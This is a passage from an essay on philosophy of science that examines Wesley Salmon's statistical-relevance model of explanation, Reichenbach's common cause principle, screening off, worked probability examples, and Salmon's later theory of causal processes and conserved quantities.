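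Under Salmon's screening-off rule, when one factor screens off another, we drop the second from the partition because it no longer has any explanatory value. We then explain the storm by the pressure drop, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 in the two cells. Salmon's measure of inhomogeneity also supports this choice. Dividing the days by pressure reduces inhomogeneity by about 0.31, compared with about 0.17 for the barometer. Using both factors reduces it no more than using pressure alone.

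Salmon emphasised that screening off is defined using only probabilities. He had answered Scriven without using a separate concept of cause, and he thought the same method would handle many similar cases. For example, we might explain a patient's measles by the spots, by contact with someone who had the disease, or by the virus, but the virus makes the other two irrelevant.

Contact with an infected person causes measles and spots are only a symptom, but the screening-off rule removes both. A cause that acts through a later one drops out just as a symptom does, so dropping out is no evidence that a factor was only a symptom. Salmon accepted that in most causal processes the later stages screen off the earlier ones. This matters little to a doctor who wants to know what is wrong with the patient, but a health official who wants to know why a school has an outbreak needs to know about the contact.

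Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, found that Reichenbach's use of "screening off" is ambiguous. It can mean that C makes no difference when D is present, or that C makes no difference whether D is present or absent. Salmon's definition also has a gap, because his formula covers only the presence of D. Suppose that, on the 800 days without a widespread pressure drop, the barometer sometimes registers a small local dip that brings a storm. There are 24 storms on the 80 days when it falls and 56 on the other 720, so the overall rate on days without a widespread drop is still 10 per cent. According to the formula, the widespread drop still screens off the barometer. But if we leave out the barometer, we merge days with a storm probability of 0.30 and days with one of about 0.08 into a single cell, and Salmon required every cell to be homogeneous. The rule is safe only if C makes no difference in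 either case.

Even when the rule picks the right factor, the result may explain little. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, compared an argument that predicts bad weather from the barometer with one that also mentions falling atmospheric pressure. He thought the second was better because some mechanism connects pressure to weather, but it still doesn't tell us what the mechanism is. Salmon's partition also leaves out the mechanism. Someone who knows the probabilities 0.80 and 0.10 can use pressure to predict a storm, but doesn't yet know how falling pressure produces one.

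### Reichenbach's common cause

The barometer and the storm have a common cause. Reichenbach generalized this in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. He held that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they happen together more often than they would if they were independent, that is, if P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

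The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists four conditions that a common cause C of A and B has to meet. A and B are independent of each other both when C is present and when it is absent, and each is more probable when C is present than when it is absent. Unlike Salmon's formula, these conditions cover both the presence and the absence of the cause.

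Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady rarely fall ill, but when one does, the other often does too. Neither makes the other ill. They usually eat together, and sometimes the restaurant serves them spoilt food. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is spoilt on 10 per cent of days, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.1 on others. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of days. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of days (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3 per cent.

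Reichenbach's conditions imply that there must be such an excess, and we can calculate its size:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For the actors this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.044, which is the difference between 7.3 and 2.9 per cent. The spoilt food accounts for the whole correlation. If we know only that the leading man is ill, the probability that the leading lady is ill is 0.43. If we know that the food was spoilt, the probability is 0.8, and learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change it. By Salmon's rule, we explain her illness by the food and leave out his illness.

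The principle concerns correlations over many days, so we cannot infer from it what happened on a particular day. On the encyclopedia's figures, the food was spoilt on about 88 per cent of the days when both actors were ill. On the rest, they fell ill separately.

Some correlations seem to have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with a high sea level tend to be years with expensive bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual defence of Reichenbach: successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so the frequencies don't estimate any underlying probability. It also notes that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the same reasoning would undermine the theatre company example. Salmon has a further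 difficulty, because he identified probabilities with long-run frequencies. He could compare years from the same period, within which the price of bread would make little difference to the sea level. But the explanation would then rest on the date, which doesn't cause high sea levels.

### The cancelled performance

Spoilt food and a barometer's fall both happen before the event we want to explain, but a correlated event can also happen after it. When both leading actors are ill, the company may cancel that evening's performance, so a cancellation is correlated with the double illness. Nobody thinks that the cancellation explains why the actors were ill. Salmon wanted to derive this by showing that the spoilt food screens off the cancellation from the illness, as the pressure screens off the barometer.

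The observed frequencies give a different result. Suppose the company cancels exactly when both actors are ill. If the food was spoilt, the probability that both are ill is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. This rises to 1 if we also learn that the company cancelled, so the food does not screen off the cancellation. The cancellation screens off the food, because both actors are certainly ill if the company cancelled, whatever they ate. By the screening-off rule, we would have to drop the spoilt food and explain the illness by the cancellation. The degree of inhomogeneity gives the same ranking, since dividing the days by cancellation reduces it by about 0.27 and dividing them by food reduces it by about 0.14.

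Making the connection less reliable doesn't help much. If the company cancels on 90 per cent of the days when both are ill and on 1 per cent of other days, the cancellation no longer screens off the food, but the food doesn't screen off the cancellation either. On days with spoilt food, the probability that both are ill is 0.99 if the company cancels and 0.15 if it doesn't, so a homogeneous partition would have to include the cancellation.

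Salmon saw the difficulty and wrote, "At this point experiment must be admitted." The management could hire substitutes who never eat with the regular cast, so that the play goes on whoever is ill. It could also cancel performances when everyone is well. Then the probability of the double illness, given spoilt food, is the same whether or not the performance takes place. For example, if the management tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to cancel, both actors are ill on 64 per cent of the days with spoilt food, whichever way the coin lands. But if the actors always eat separately, the double illness becomes rarer, even if the number of cancellations stays the same. Salmon concluded that we can influence an event by tampering with its causes but not by tampering with its effects.

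The experiment gives the right answer, but it goes beyond Salmon's model as he had set it out. The reference class for the question "Why were both actors ill?" is the company's ordinary days on tour, and in that class cancellation is relevant to illness. The days on which a coin toss determines whether the show is cancelled are a different class, with different frequencies. To use those frequencies to explain an illness on an ordinary day, we need some reason why the irrelevance of cancellation in the experiment should carry over to ordinary days. The obvious reason is that cancellations don't cause illness in either class, but Salmon was trying to avoid relying on that kind of fact.

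In Salmon's defence, experimental results are also frequencies, and scientists rely on them constantly. He had already used controlled tests to dismiss vitamin C. But a proper experiment is difficult to define in purely statistical terms. If the management cancels whenever it hears coughing backstage, it is deciding when to cancel, but cancellations are still correlated with illness. We could require that the decisions have no correlation with illness, but then the result would follow from the definition and the experiment would show nothing. The coin is a good method because it settles whether the performance takes place and has no other connection with the actors' health, which is a causal claim.

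According to Glymour, Reichenbach thought that a common effect usually meets the same four conditions as a common cause. Glymour shows that this is impossible if each factor is either present or absent and the two causes are independent. Suppose the company also cancels when the theatre floods, and that floods are unrelated to illness. Among the evenings when the company cancelled, those without a flood must be evenings of illness. Knowing that a common effect occurred therefore makes independent causes correlated. Reichenbach ruled out later events as explanations because he regarded "final causes" as incompatible with the second law of thermodynamics.

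This pattern can sometimes reveal the direction of causes from observation alone. If X and Z are independent but become correlated once we know Y, and no common causes are missing from the data, X and Z are both causes of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modern methods of inferring causes from data look for this pattern. The pattern that Reichenbach and Salmon relied on, in which Y screens off X from Z, is less informative because Y may be either a common cause of X and Z or an intermediate step from one to the other.

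Salmon's 1977 definition of homogeneity considers only events earlier than the outcome, so it excludes the cancellation because of its date. This solution is simpler and probably better, but it no longer derives the direction of explanation from the statistics, which he had hoped to do in 1971.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Sylvain Bromberger supplied the other well-known example of an argument that seems to explain a cause by its effect. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the position of the sun, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the position of the sun. Both arguments are valid and use the same laws, but only the first is an explanation. This is a problem for Hempel, who thought that a valid argument from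 laws and facts explains its conclusion.

Salmon first answered by appealing to the order of events. The pole seems to cast its shadow at once, but light takes time to travel, and the pole absorbs some of the light before the light that passes beside it reaches the ground. So the pole produces the shadow, not the reverse. Since Salmon didn't think explanations are arguments, he could accept that we can infer the pole's height from its shadow without having to call the inference an explanation.

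He then tried to get the same result from statistics. He imagined the flagpole as two parts, a top and a bottom, which are in place together far more often than they would be by chance. The standing pole is therefore a coincidence that needs explaining, like the double illness. The common cause is the work of the makers who put the parts together, and the shadow is a common effect. Salmon argued that the makers' work screens off the shadow, because whether they succeed in assembling the pole does not depend on whether there is a shadow.

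But this is true only if something disturbs the usual connection between poles and shadows. On an ordinary sunny day, a shadow is very good evidence that the pole is standing, and may be better evidence than the makers having gone to work, since they might have left the job unfinished. Salmon therefore had to imagine cases where the pole stands without a shadow, because extra lamps light up the ground or mirrors deflect the sun's rays, and cases where someone produces the shadow by other means. He acknowledged that the flagpole might need "the same sort of appeal to experiment" as the theatre company.

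His version also changes the question. Bromberger asked about the pole's height, while Salmon explained why its two parts are together. We can repair this by taking the drawings, which specify a height of 10 metres, as the common cause. The drawings would then explain the height, and they would screen off the shadow if someone varied the shadow's length independently, for example with a movable lamp. Without the lamp, a careful observer who measures the shadow can work out the height more accurately than someone who has only the drawings, because builders don't follow drawings exactly.

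Salmon regarded these asymmetries as very general facts about the world, not matters of logic, so they might not hold in a different universe. He wrote that he was "not at all confident" that screening off could fully account for the kind of relevance an explanation needs, though he hoped it would be part of such an account. He added that he would have serious misgivings about his whole theory if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms.

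### Missing causes and perfect indicators

We can rule out the barometer without an experiment, because the ordinary record includes faulty barometers and sealed houses. But the rule can show that D screens off C only if D is on our list of factors. Someone who has never heard of atmospheric pressure will divide the days by the barometer, get probabilities of 0.585 and 0.12, and have no other factor on their list that removes the barometer. Salmon's strict definition still gives the right result, because the barometer's cells are not objectively homogeneous, whether or not anyone knows how to divide them. But this is little help in practice, where we can compare only the factors we have thought of.

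Papineau (1988) pointed out that the correlation between two effects disappears only if we control for every common cause they share. Suppose the actors also travel together, and a virus goes round the company on 10 per cent of the days without spoilt food. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.55 on those days and 0.05 on the other days without spoilt food, so the average across all days without spoilt food is still 0.1. If we control for the food but not the virus, the leading man's illness remains relevant to the leading lady's, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.325 on days without spoilt food. A partition built from the food and his illness would keep both factors, although his illness did not cause hers.

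A cause can also fail to screen off a spurious correlate if we describe the cause too crudely. Suppose that half of the pressure drops in the barometer example are deep and half are shallow. The barometer always falls when the drop is deep and falls 80 per cent of the time when it is shallow. Storms follow 95 per cent of deep drops and 65 per cent of shallow ones. Across all days when the pressure drops, the figures are the same as before, with the barometer falling on 90 per cent of days and storms following on 80 per cent. But the barometer now carries information about how deep the drop was. If we record only that the pressure dropped, the probability of a storm is about 0.82 when the barometer falls and 0.65 when it does not. The pressure drop no longer screens off the barometer, even though the barometer still has no effect on the weather. We would have to record the depth of the drop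 to screen the barometer off.

The rule also fails when the indicator is perfect. Suppose the barometer falls on every day when the pressure drops and on no others. The probability of a storm is then 0.80 given the pressure drop, the barometer's fall, or both. Adding either factor to the other makes no difference, so neither screens off the other. They pick out the same days and remove the same degree of inhomogeneity, 0.31, so the statistics give no reason to choose the pressure over the barometer as the cause. Glymour quotes Reichenbach's remark that his equation for screening off holds trivially when one event always accompanies another. Reichenbach added inequalities to exclude such cases, which prevents a false result but leaves open which factor is the cause.

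Real barometers are imperfect, but a very good one causes nearly the same difficulty. If it is wrong on one day in a thousand, ten years of records will include about four days on which the barometer and the pressure disagree, and probably no more than one on which the pressure dropped but the reading stayed high. That is far too few to estimate how often storms follow in such cases. We could create more of these cases by holding the needle still or moving it by hand, but that would again be an experiment.

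## Why statistical relevance was not enough

In 1971 Salmon asked what more anyone could want from an explanation than the relevant factors and their probabilities. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) answered that we also want the causes behind those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* quotes him: "I no longer believe that the assemblage of relevant factors provides a complete explanation". He also doubted that it provided much of an explanation.

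Salmon's move from statistical relevance to causes took most of the 1970s. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances* that the papers in Salmon's 1971 book had first appeared in 1970 or just before. Salmon recalled that by about then he already saw no obvious place in his model for theories about unobservable things. The psychologist James Greeno tried to provide one, but Salmon, who commented on the attempt in *Explanation and Relevance*, thought it did not work. Salmon then looked for his own solution. He proposed the title "Theoretical Explanation" for a 1973 conference in Bristol, but found that he had written a paper about causes. He gave the 1978 paper as a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in San Francisco, and drafted several chapters of the 1984 book later that year on a visit to Australia.

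### The same probabilities from different causes

Different arrangements of causes can produce exactly the same statistical relevance relations, so a list of those relations need not show which causes are at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on explanation treats this as a fundamental objection to the 1971 model.

In the barometer example, a pressure drop (D) causes both the barometer's fall (C) and the storm (S), an arrangement called a fork. In a chain, C causes D and D causes S. Suppose that 260 of a school's 1,000 pupils sit next to an infected classmate. Of these, 180 catch the infection, as do 20 of the other 740. A rash appears on 80 per cent of the infected pupils and 10 per cent of the rest, wherever they sit. This is a chain in which C is exposure, D is infection and S is a rash, yet every number is the same as in the barometer table. For example, 144 of the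 180 pupils who were exposed and infected have a rash, and there were storms on 144 of the 180 days when both the pressure and the barometer fell.

This match does not depend on the particular figures. In a fork, the probability that all three things happen is P(D) × P(C | D) × P(S | D). In a chain, it is P(C) × P(D | C) × P(S | D). Since P(D) × P(C | D) and P(C) × P(D | C) both equal P(C and D), we can always choose the numbers in a chain to match those in a fork.

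Salmon's rule keeps D and drops C in both the school and weather examples. But exposure causes rashes, while barometers don't cause storms. If the school kept infected children at home, so that nobody was exposed, and all the pupils then had the same rates as the 740, we would expect about 119 rashes instead of 240. If we destroyed every barometer, there would still be storms on 240 days.

We can tell these two cases apart by the order of events, because a barometer falls after the pressure does, while exposure comes before infection. But the order of events is not always enough. The pupils who sit together might also ride the same bus and catch the infection there on the way home. Then the seating has no effect on their health, although the order of events and all the figures could be the same. Adding the bus to the partition would not help, because it makes no difference to the rash once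 we know who is infected. The homogeneous partition for the rash has the same two cells whether the infection spreads in the classroom or on the bus.

Infection is the right explanation of the rash in either case, as a defender of the model could reply, but the statistics alone don't guarantee that. A chain that runs the other way, from S to D to C, fits the same statistics. If S were the exposure and C the rash, the later infection would, under the model, explain why a pupil was exposed. Salmon could block this only by excluding later events, as he did in 1977.

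### Relevance relations that need explaining

Salmon's own argument in 1978 began with a being that the French mathematician Laplace had imagined, which knows every regularity in nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. Salmon asked what this being would still lack if it wanted to understand the world and not only predict it. He later thought this was an inept way to put the question, since a being that knows everything has no reason to ask why. But he kept his answer, which was knowledge of causes. He wrote that noncausal regularities "cry out to be explained".

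One of Salmon's examples was leukaemia among soldiers who watched Smokey, a 1957 nuclear test. Studies of survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that the probability of leukaemia depends closely on a person's distance from the explosion, so a partition by distance would satisfy the 1971 model, at least roughly. In 1978 Salmon still thought that a soldier's distance helps to explain his leukaemia, even though far fewer than one in a hundred of the Smokey soldiers developed it. But he now wanted to know why distance matters. It matters because the explosion releases radiation, which travels outwards, reaches people at different distances in different doses, and makes their cells susceptible to leukaemia.

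The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, shows the same need more sharply. We can calculate how much air somebody blew into an air mattress from its volume, temperature and pressure, but the present pressure doesn't explain why they blew in that much. Salmon concluded that a law must be causal to explain an event like this, and that explanations run from causes to their effects, which come later. In his view, the gas law had little or no explanatory power until physicists derived it from the motion of molecules.

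Salmon needed only the claim that the figures for distance leave out something we want to know. He could grant that citing radiation just moves the question back a step, since we can then ask why radiation damages cells and why the chemistry of the damage works as it does. That point counts more against his further claim that the missing element is always a cause. James Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* gives the example of a fast-moving clock, which runs slow because of the geometry of space and time. Relativity explains this without citing any process that acts on the clock.

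### Causes that do not screen off their effects

In 1971 Salmon relied on Reichenbach's idea that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, as the spoilt food does with the two actors' illnesses. Reichenbach called this pattern a conjunctive fork.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen convinced Salmon that some common causes do not screen off their effects from each other. Salmon's main example was Compton scattering, in which a photon, a particle of light, strikes an electron and gives it some of its energy. Suppose the photon leaves with energy E1 with probability 0.1, and the electron leaves with the remainder, E2, also with probability 0.1. The two energies have to add up to the original energy, so each result happens only when the other does, and they occur together with probability 0.1. If the collision screened off one result from the other, that probability would be 0.01.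 Salmon called this an interactive fork.

This case is awkward for the screening-off rule because the correlation remains even when we know the common cause. Given the collision alone, the electron has energy E2 with probability 0.1, but if we also know that the photon left with E1, the probability is 1. Dividing the collisions by the photon's energy would therefore remove all the inhomogeneity, which is 0.36 on Salmon's scale, and the photon's energy would seem to explain the electron's perfectly. But neither result causes the other. Salmon's 1977 restriction to earlier events excludes the photon's final energy, because the two particles leave together. The partition then contains only the collision, which gives each result a probability of 0.1 but does not capture that they always occur together.

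A cause can fail to screen off its effects because we have described it too crudely, as we saw with deep and shallow pressure drops. Collisions between billiard balls are probably like this. If we know only that the balls collided, we can learn something about one ball's path from the other's. Once we know their exact speeds and the angle of impact, which fix both paths, one path adds nothing to what we know about the other. Salmon chose Compton scattering because physicists have good reason to think that no description of the collision, however detailed, would allow anyone to predict the energies with certainty. His argument therefore depends on quantum physics, and someone who believed that hidden details fix the energies could resist it.

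We can't identify an interaction by its statistics either. In an interactive fork, the two effects occur together, given the cause, more often than they would if they were independent. The same is true of the effects of a pressure drop when the drop is described crudely. Given a drop, the barometer falls with probability 0.9 and a storm follows with probability 0.8. If the two were independent given the drop, both would happen with probability 0.72, but the actual probability is 0.735. We need the physics to distinguish the collision, where the photon and the electron change each other, from the weather, where the storm and the barometer don't. Salmon came to distinguish what he called statistical causality, which concerns screening off and conjunctive forks, from aleatory causality, which concerns the processes and interactions that produce events and can't be defined in statistical terms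 alone.

### Explaining by things nobody can observe

Gases illustrate the gap that Salmon noticed around 1970. Heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, and physicists explain this by saying that the gas consists of molecules, which move faster and strike the walls harder. In Salmon's model, an explanation has to divide the reference class. Consisting of molecules doesn't divide the class of gases, because it is true of all of them. The speed of the molecules differs between samples, but their average kinetic energy rises exactly in step with the temperature. Dividing the samples by average molecular energy therefore gives the same cells as dividing them by temperature, so the statistics provide no reason to mention molecules.

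Greeno measured a theory's value by how much it improves our predictions. This naturally extends the idea of relevance, but it still gives no reason to mention molecules when a thermometer predicts just as well. By 1978 Salmon thought he had a better approach, based on common causes.

Salmon's example was Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. Physicists can calculate it from the jittering of smoke particles in a gas, which lets them work out the mass of the molecules that strike the particles. They can also find it by passing an electric current through a solution of a silver salt. It takes 96,487 coulombs of charge to deposit one mole of silver, and each electron carries about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the number is about 6.02 × 10²³. The two results agree within experimental error. Salmon thought that if there were no atoms or molecules, this agreement would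 be as miraculous as the number of grapes in California equalling the number of coffee beans in Brazil every year. Early in the twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin had listed thirteen methods that agreed on the number, and Salmon's 1984 book discussed five.

One could find molecular theory useful for prediction and still doubt that molecules exist, holding only that a gas behaves *as if* it consisted of particles. Salmon thought this was a fair reply to the evidence from any one method of measurement, but a poor reply to the agreement among methods. Whether or not he was right, he couldn't have made this argument with his 1971 model, which relies on frequencies. He acknowledged that the common cause here is a constant underlying structure rather than an event, and we have no collection of worlds, some with atoms and some without, in which to count how often the measurements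 agree. The argument depends on a judgement, unsupported by any frequency, about what would be a coincidence.

### Causes that make their effects less likely

A cause can also lower the probability of its effect. In Salmon's game with two crooked pennies, choosing the penny biased towards tails reduces the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but if that penny lands heads, tossing it produced the result. Such cases are a serious problem for any definition of a cause as something that makes its effect more probable.

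Cases where the explaining facts lower the probability of the event are less of a problem for the 1971 model. In presenting it, Salmon wrote that an increase in probability is "merely a pleasant by-product" of something more fundamental. His text therefore contradicts the simplified summary in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, in which the explaining facts increase the probability of the event.

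It is harder to tell whether these cases influenced Salmon's later views. In 1978 he drew on Reichenbach's and Patrick Suppes's theories of probabilistic causation, and Reichenbach's common causes have to raise the probability of their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon became convinced that his notion of a continuous causal process could handle many puzzling cases that defeated such theories, and he argued this in a 1980 paper. Causes that lower the probability of their effects may have been among those cases. But he gave other reasons why relevance relations are not enough, so such causes probably affected his choice of a causal theory more than his decision to look for one.

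### The statistical-relevance basis

Commentators often say that Salmon abandoned the statistical-relevance model in favour of a causal one. James Fetzer's *Wesley Salmon's Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1987), a critical notice of Salmon's 1984 book, concludes that Salmon had not just refined his earlier account but "actually abandoned it". On Woodward's reading of the book, Salmon by no means wanted to give up the model entirely.

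The book describes explanation as a "two-stage affair". An investigator first finds the partition and probabilities that the 1971 model required, which Salmon now called the S-R basis, and then describes the causal processes and interactions that account for those probabilities. In the leukaemia case, the S-R basis would be the rates of the disease at different distances from the explosion, and the causal stage would describe the radiation and its effects on cells. According to Woodward, the statistics are evidence for the causal claims, and only the causal claims explain.

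Fetzer is right that Salmon abandoned the central thesis of 1971, that relevance relations can be enough to explain an event. But Salmon largely kept his method of describing those relations, including the partition and a longer definition of objective homogeneity. He also kept the claim that we can explain improbable events, such as the decay of a carbon-14 atom within a short time, and the consequence that the same facts can explain why an event happened on one occasion and why it didn't on another.

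Salmon's view also changed after 1984. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objected in 1995 that a network of causal processes doesn't show which properties of those processes matter to the outcome. Salmon replied in 1997 that neither relevance relations nor the causal processes that connect them explain anything alone. This is close to his 1978 position, which included the relevant factors and their probabilities as parts of an explanation.

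The 1984 version has its own problem. If the statistics are only evidence, it is not obvious why they have to meet such a strict standard. A doctor can have good evidence that smoking causes cancer without knowing every factor that affects the risk. Woodward makes much the same objection as Lehman, using Salmon's main example of an S-R basis, juvenile delinquency. Salmon divided American teenagers by social class, religious background and their parents' marital status, but finer differences in income, schooling, upbringing and the local courts would presumably also change the delinquency rates.

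Woodward adds that the stages don't describe quantum mechanics well either. Physicists derive the probabilities from the theory and test them against observed frequencies. It would be mad, he writes, to try to arrive at quantum mechanics by looking for correlations in records of radioactive decay. He also doubts that such a theory explains individual events. He prefers the view that it explains why a carbon-14 atom has a certain probability of decaying in a given period, but not why this atom decayed. This avoids the awkward result that the same facts explain opposite outcomes. The drawback is that we could then explain why a soldier near the explosion had a higher risk of leukaemia, but not why he developed it.

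Stephen Turner (1982), in *On the Relevance of Statistical Relevance Theory*, noted that Salmon used examples from the social sciences to show that statistics can explain, but examples from the natural sciences to show what causal relevance is. Turner thought that this concealed difficulties. It leaves unclear what the causal stage would look like for delinquency, where nothing as definite as radiation passes from a parent's divorce to a theft. The leukaemia example does combine population statistics with a known physical process, but it comes from medicine and physics, where Salmon's causal theory fits best.

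### Whether causal graphs could have saved the model

Salmon gave up on relevance relations before researchers developed the modern methods for inferring causes from them. These methods use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. They usually assume the causal Markov condition, which generalises screening off. Under this condition, each variable is independent of all the others, except possibly its effects, given its direct causes.

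A chain and a fork of three variables imply the same independence, so no method that looks only at independencies can tell them apart. A fourth variable can help. For example, the pressure might drop on 20 per cent of days, with the barometer always falling when it does. Pranksters also push the needle down on 10 per cent of days, chosen without regard to the weather. In 1,000 days we would expect the needle to fall on 280. Pranks and pressure drops are independent over the whole period, but not among those 280 days, because the pressure dropped on all 180 without a prank and on only 20 of the 100 with one.

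As with the floods and the actors' illnesses, this pattern indicates a common effect, so the arrows run from the pranks and the pressure to the barometer. If the barometer controlled the pressure, pressure drops would be more common on days with a prank. They aren't, which rules out the chain from barometer to pressure to storm. The pranks play the same role as the coin that decided whether the theatre company would perform, but here the evidence comes from ordinary records. To establish that the pressure causes the storm and not the reverse, we would need another variable, such as a source of moisture that affects storms but is unrelated to the pressure.

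This partly achieves what Salmon hoped for in 1971, since we can infer the direction of some causes from frequencies. But the inference requires assumptions about causes. We have to assume that no unrecorded factor causes two or more of our variables, or else accept weaker conclusions. We also have to assume the Markov condition, which Compton scattering violates if Salmon was right about it. Anyone who applied such a method to the energies of the photon and the electron would find them correlated even given the collision, and would have to add an arrow between them or a hidden cause that doesn't exist.

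A further assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables are not independent merely because opposite effects cancel. Suppose that half of the women who don't take a contraceptive pill become pregnant in a year, and that pregnancy adds 2 in 1,000 to the risk of a blood clot. The pill prevents every pregnancy but itself adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk. Clots are then equally common among women who take the pill and women who don't, although the pill causes some of them. Among women who are not pregnant, those who take the pill have more clots. A researcher who assumed faithfulness and ignored the order of events would conclude that pregnancy is a common effect of the pill and blood clots, and so that clots cause pregnancy. Salmon's partition does better in this case because it divides the women by both the pill and pregnancy, and so keeps the pill as a relevant factor.

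With these assumptions, a researcher can often narrow down the possible graphs and sometimes settle on one. That would have helped Salmon greatly to choose among relevant factors. But the explanation would then come from the arrows, and the relevance relations would be evidence for them, as in the 1984 account. Woodward made a similar observation about regression and related methods in the social sciences, where researchers infer causes from correlations together with nonstatistical information. The graph would also leave out part of what Salmon wanted from the causal stage. An arrow from pressure to storms means that a change in pressure would change the storms, but it doesn't describe what happens in the air between them.

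## Causal processes and interactions

Salmon's causal theory describes what happens between a cause and its effect. Hempel had ended *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* by writing that explanations show that events fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon wanted explanations to show how events fit into a causal network, made up of processes, which carry influence from place to place, and interactions, in which processes change each other.

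### Beams of light and spots of light

For Salmon, a process is anything whose properties show some continuity over time, such as a ball in flight, a beam of light or a moving shadow. He took this concept as basic. In his Kyoto talk *Causation*, Salmon (2000) recommended setting aside the words "cause" and "effect" for a while and starting from processes, interactions and transmission.

Salmon distinguished causal processes, which carry influence, from pseudo-processes, which don't. His favourite example was a spotlight that rotates at the centre of a circular room. The beam travels from the lamp to the wall, and the spot travels around the wall. A red filter placed in the beam near the lamp makes the beam red from there to the wall. A piece of red cellophane stuck on the wall turns the spot red as it crosses the cellophane, but the spot then goes back to white. Salmon therefore called the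 beam a causal process and the spot a pseudo-process. A moving shadow is also a pseudo-process.

Physics gives an independent reason for the distinction. In special relativity, the ban on travelling faster than light applies only to processes that can carry influence, so a spot of light can move faster than light. If a laser turns once a second, its spot will cross any wall more than about 48,000 kilometres away faster than light. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, explains that this breaks no law because nobody could use the spot to send a message along the wall. If someone dims it at one point, it is back to full brightness at the next.

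Salmon counted a process as causal if it *can* transmit a mark, even if nobody ever marks it. A mark is a change in some characteristic of a process, produced by an interaction at one place. The process transmits the mark from A to B if the change is present at B and at every stage in between, without any further intervention. A baseball passes this test because a scuff made with sandpaper stays on the ball. Salmon regarded the ability to transmit a mark as only a symptom that the process is transmitting something of its own, which he described as information, structure and causal influence.

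Salmon explained how a process transmits a mark without appealing to hidden powers, which David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century nobody ever observes. He adapted Bertrand Russell's answer to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. To say that an arrow moves from A to B just means that it is at each point in between at the corresponding moment. Similarly, to say that a process transmits a mark just means that the mark is there at each stage. Salmon called this the at-at theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that causal processes were the connections Hume had looked for and failed to find.

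The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thought of a case in which a pseudo-process seems to pass the test. Just before the spot reaches the red cellophane, someone puts a red lens on the lamp. The spot turns red at the cellophane and stays red all the way round, with no further interference at the wall. Salmon responded by adding the condition that a change counts as a mark only if the process would have stayed the same without the interaction. The change in the spot doesn't count, because the spot would have turned red without the cellophane.

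Salmon's definition of an interaction has a similar condition. Two processes interact if they meet and each changes in a lasting way that it wouldn't have without the meeting. A collision that dents two cars is an interaction, and so is Compton scattering, in which a photon strikes an electron. Two beams of light that cross don't interact, because they continue as they would have without meeting. Marking a process is also an interaction, so the definition of a mark depends on the definition of an interaction.

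On Salmon's account, an explanation of an event describes the processes and interactions that led to it, which he called the etiological aspect, and those that make it up, which he called the constitutive aspect. For a soldier who developed leukaemia after the Smokey test, the etiological aspect traces the radiation from the explosion to his body, and the constitutive aspect describes what is happening in his blood and marrow. The constitutive aspect also gives molecules a place in explanations that they lacked in the 1971 model. The pressure of a gas consists of its molecules hitting the walls of the container, so they belong in an explanation of the pressure even if mentioning them doesn't improve any prediction.

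### Marks and conserved quantities

Salmon regretted using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. He had no general analysis of them, but he thought experiments could test the ones he needed. We can mark some of a set of similar processes, leave the rest alone, and see whether the marked ones differ. He also pointed out that Hempel's theory had a comparable weakness in its distinction between laws and accidental generalisations.

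Philip Kitcher described a case that Salmon's definitions get wrong. A vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow. Someone throws an object that lands across the edge of the shadow and slides along with it at the same speed. This changes the shadow's outline, which stays changed. By Salmon's definition the shadow has transmitted a mark, although shadows are a standard example of pseudo-processes.

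The philosopher Phil Dowe wanted to replace the mark criterion altogether. Dowe (1992) argued that Salmon's theory was circular and too vague at a crucial point, that its statistical forks did not serve their purpose, and that Salmon had not shown how it avoids Hume's objection to hidden powers. Dowe's alternative uses conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals stay constant in a system that nothing outside affects. He defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity. A moving ball has momentum, for example, unlike its shadow. An interaction is a meeting of such paths in which they exchange a conserved quantity.

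In *Causality Without Counterfactuals* (1994), Salmon accepted a modified version of Dowe's proposal. He insisted that a causal process must transmit the quantity, not merely have it. In his 1997 wording, a process transmits the quantity from A to B when it has a fixed amount of it at every stage from A to B, with no interaction in between that exchanges it. He thought the definition's great advantage was that it mentions only what processes actually have, not what they could do. The definition also covers meetings in which two processes become one, as when a snake swallows a mouse, or one becomes two, as when a cell divides. Salmon still recommended using marks to find out which processes are causal.

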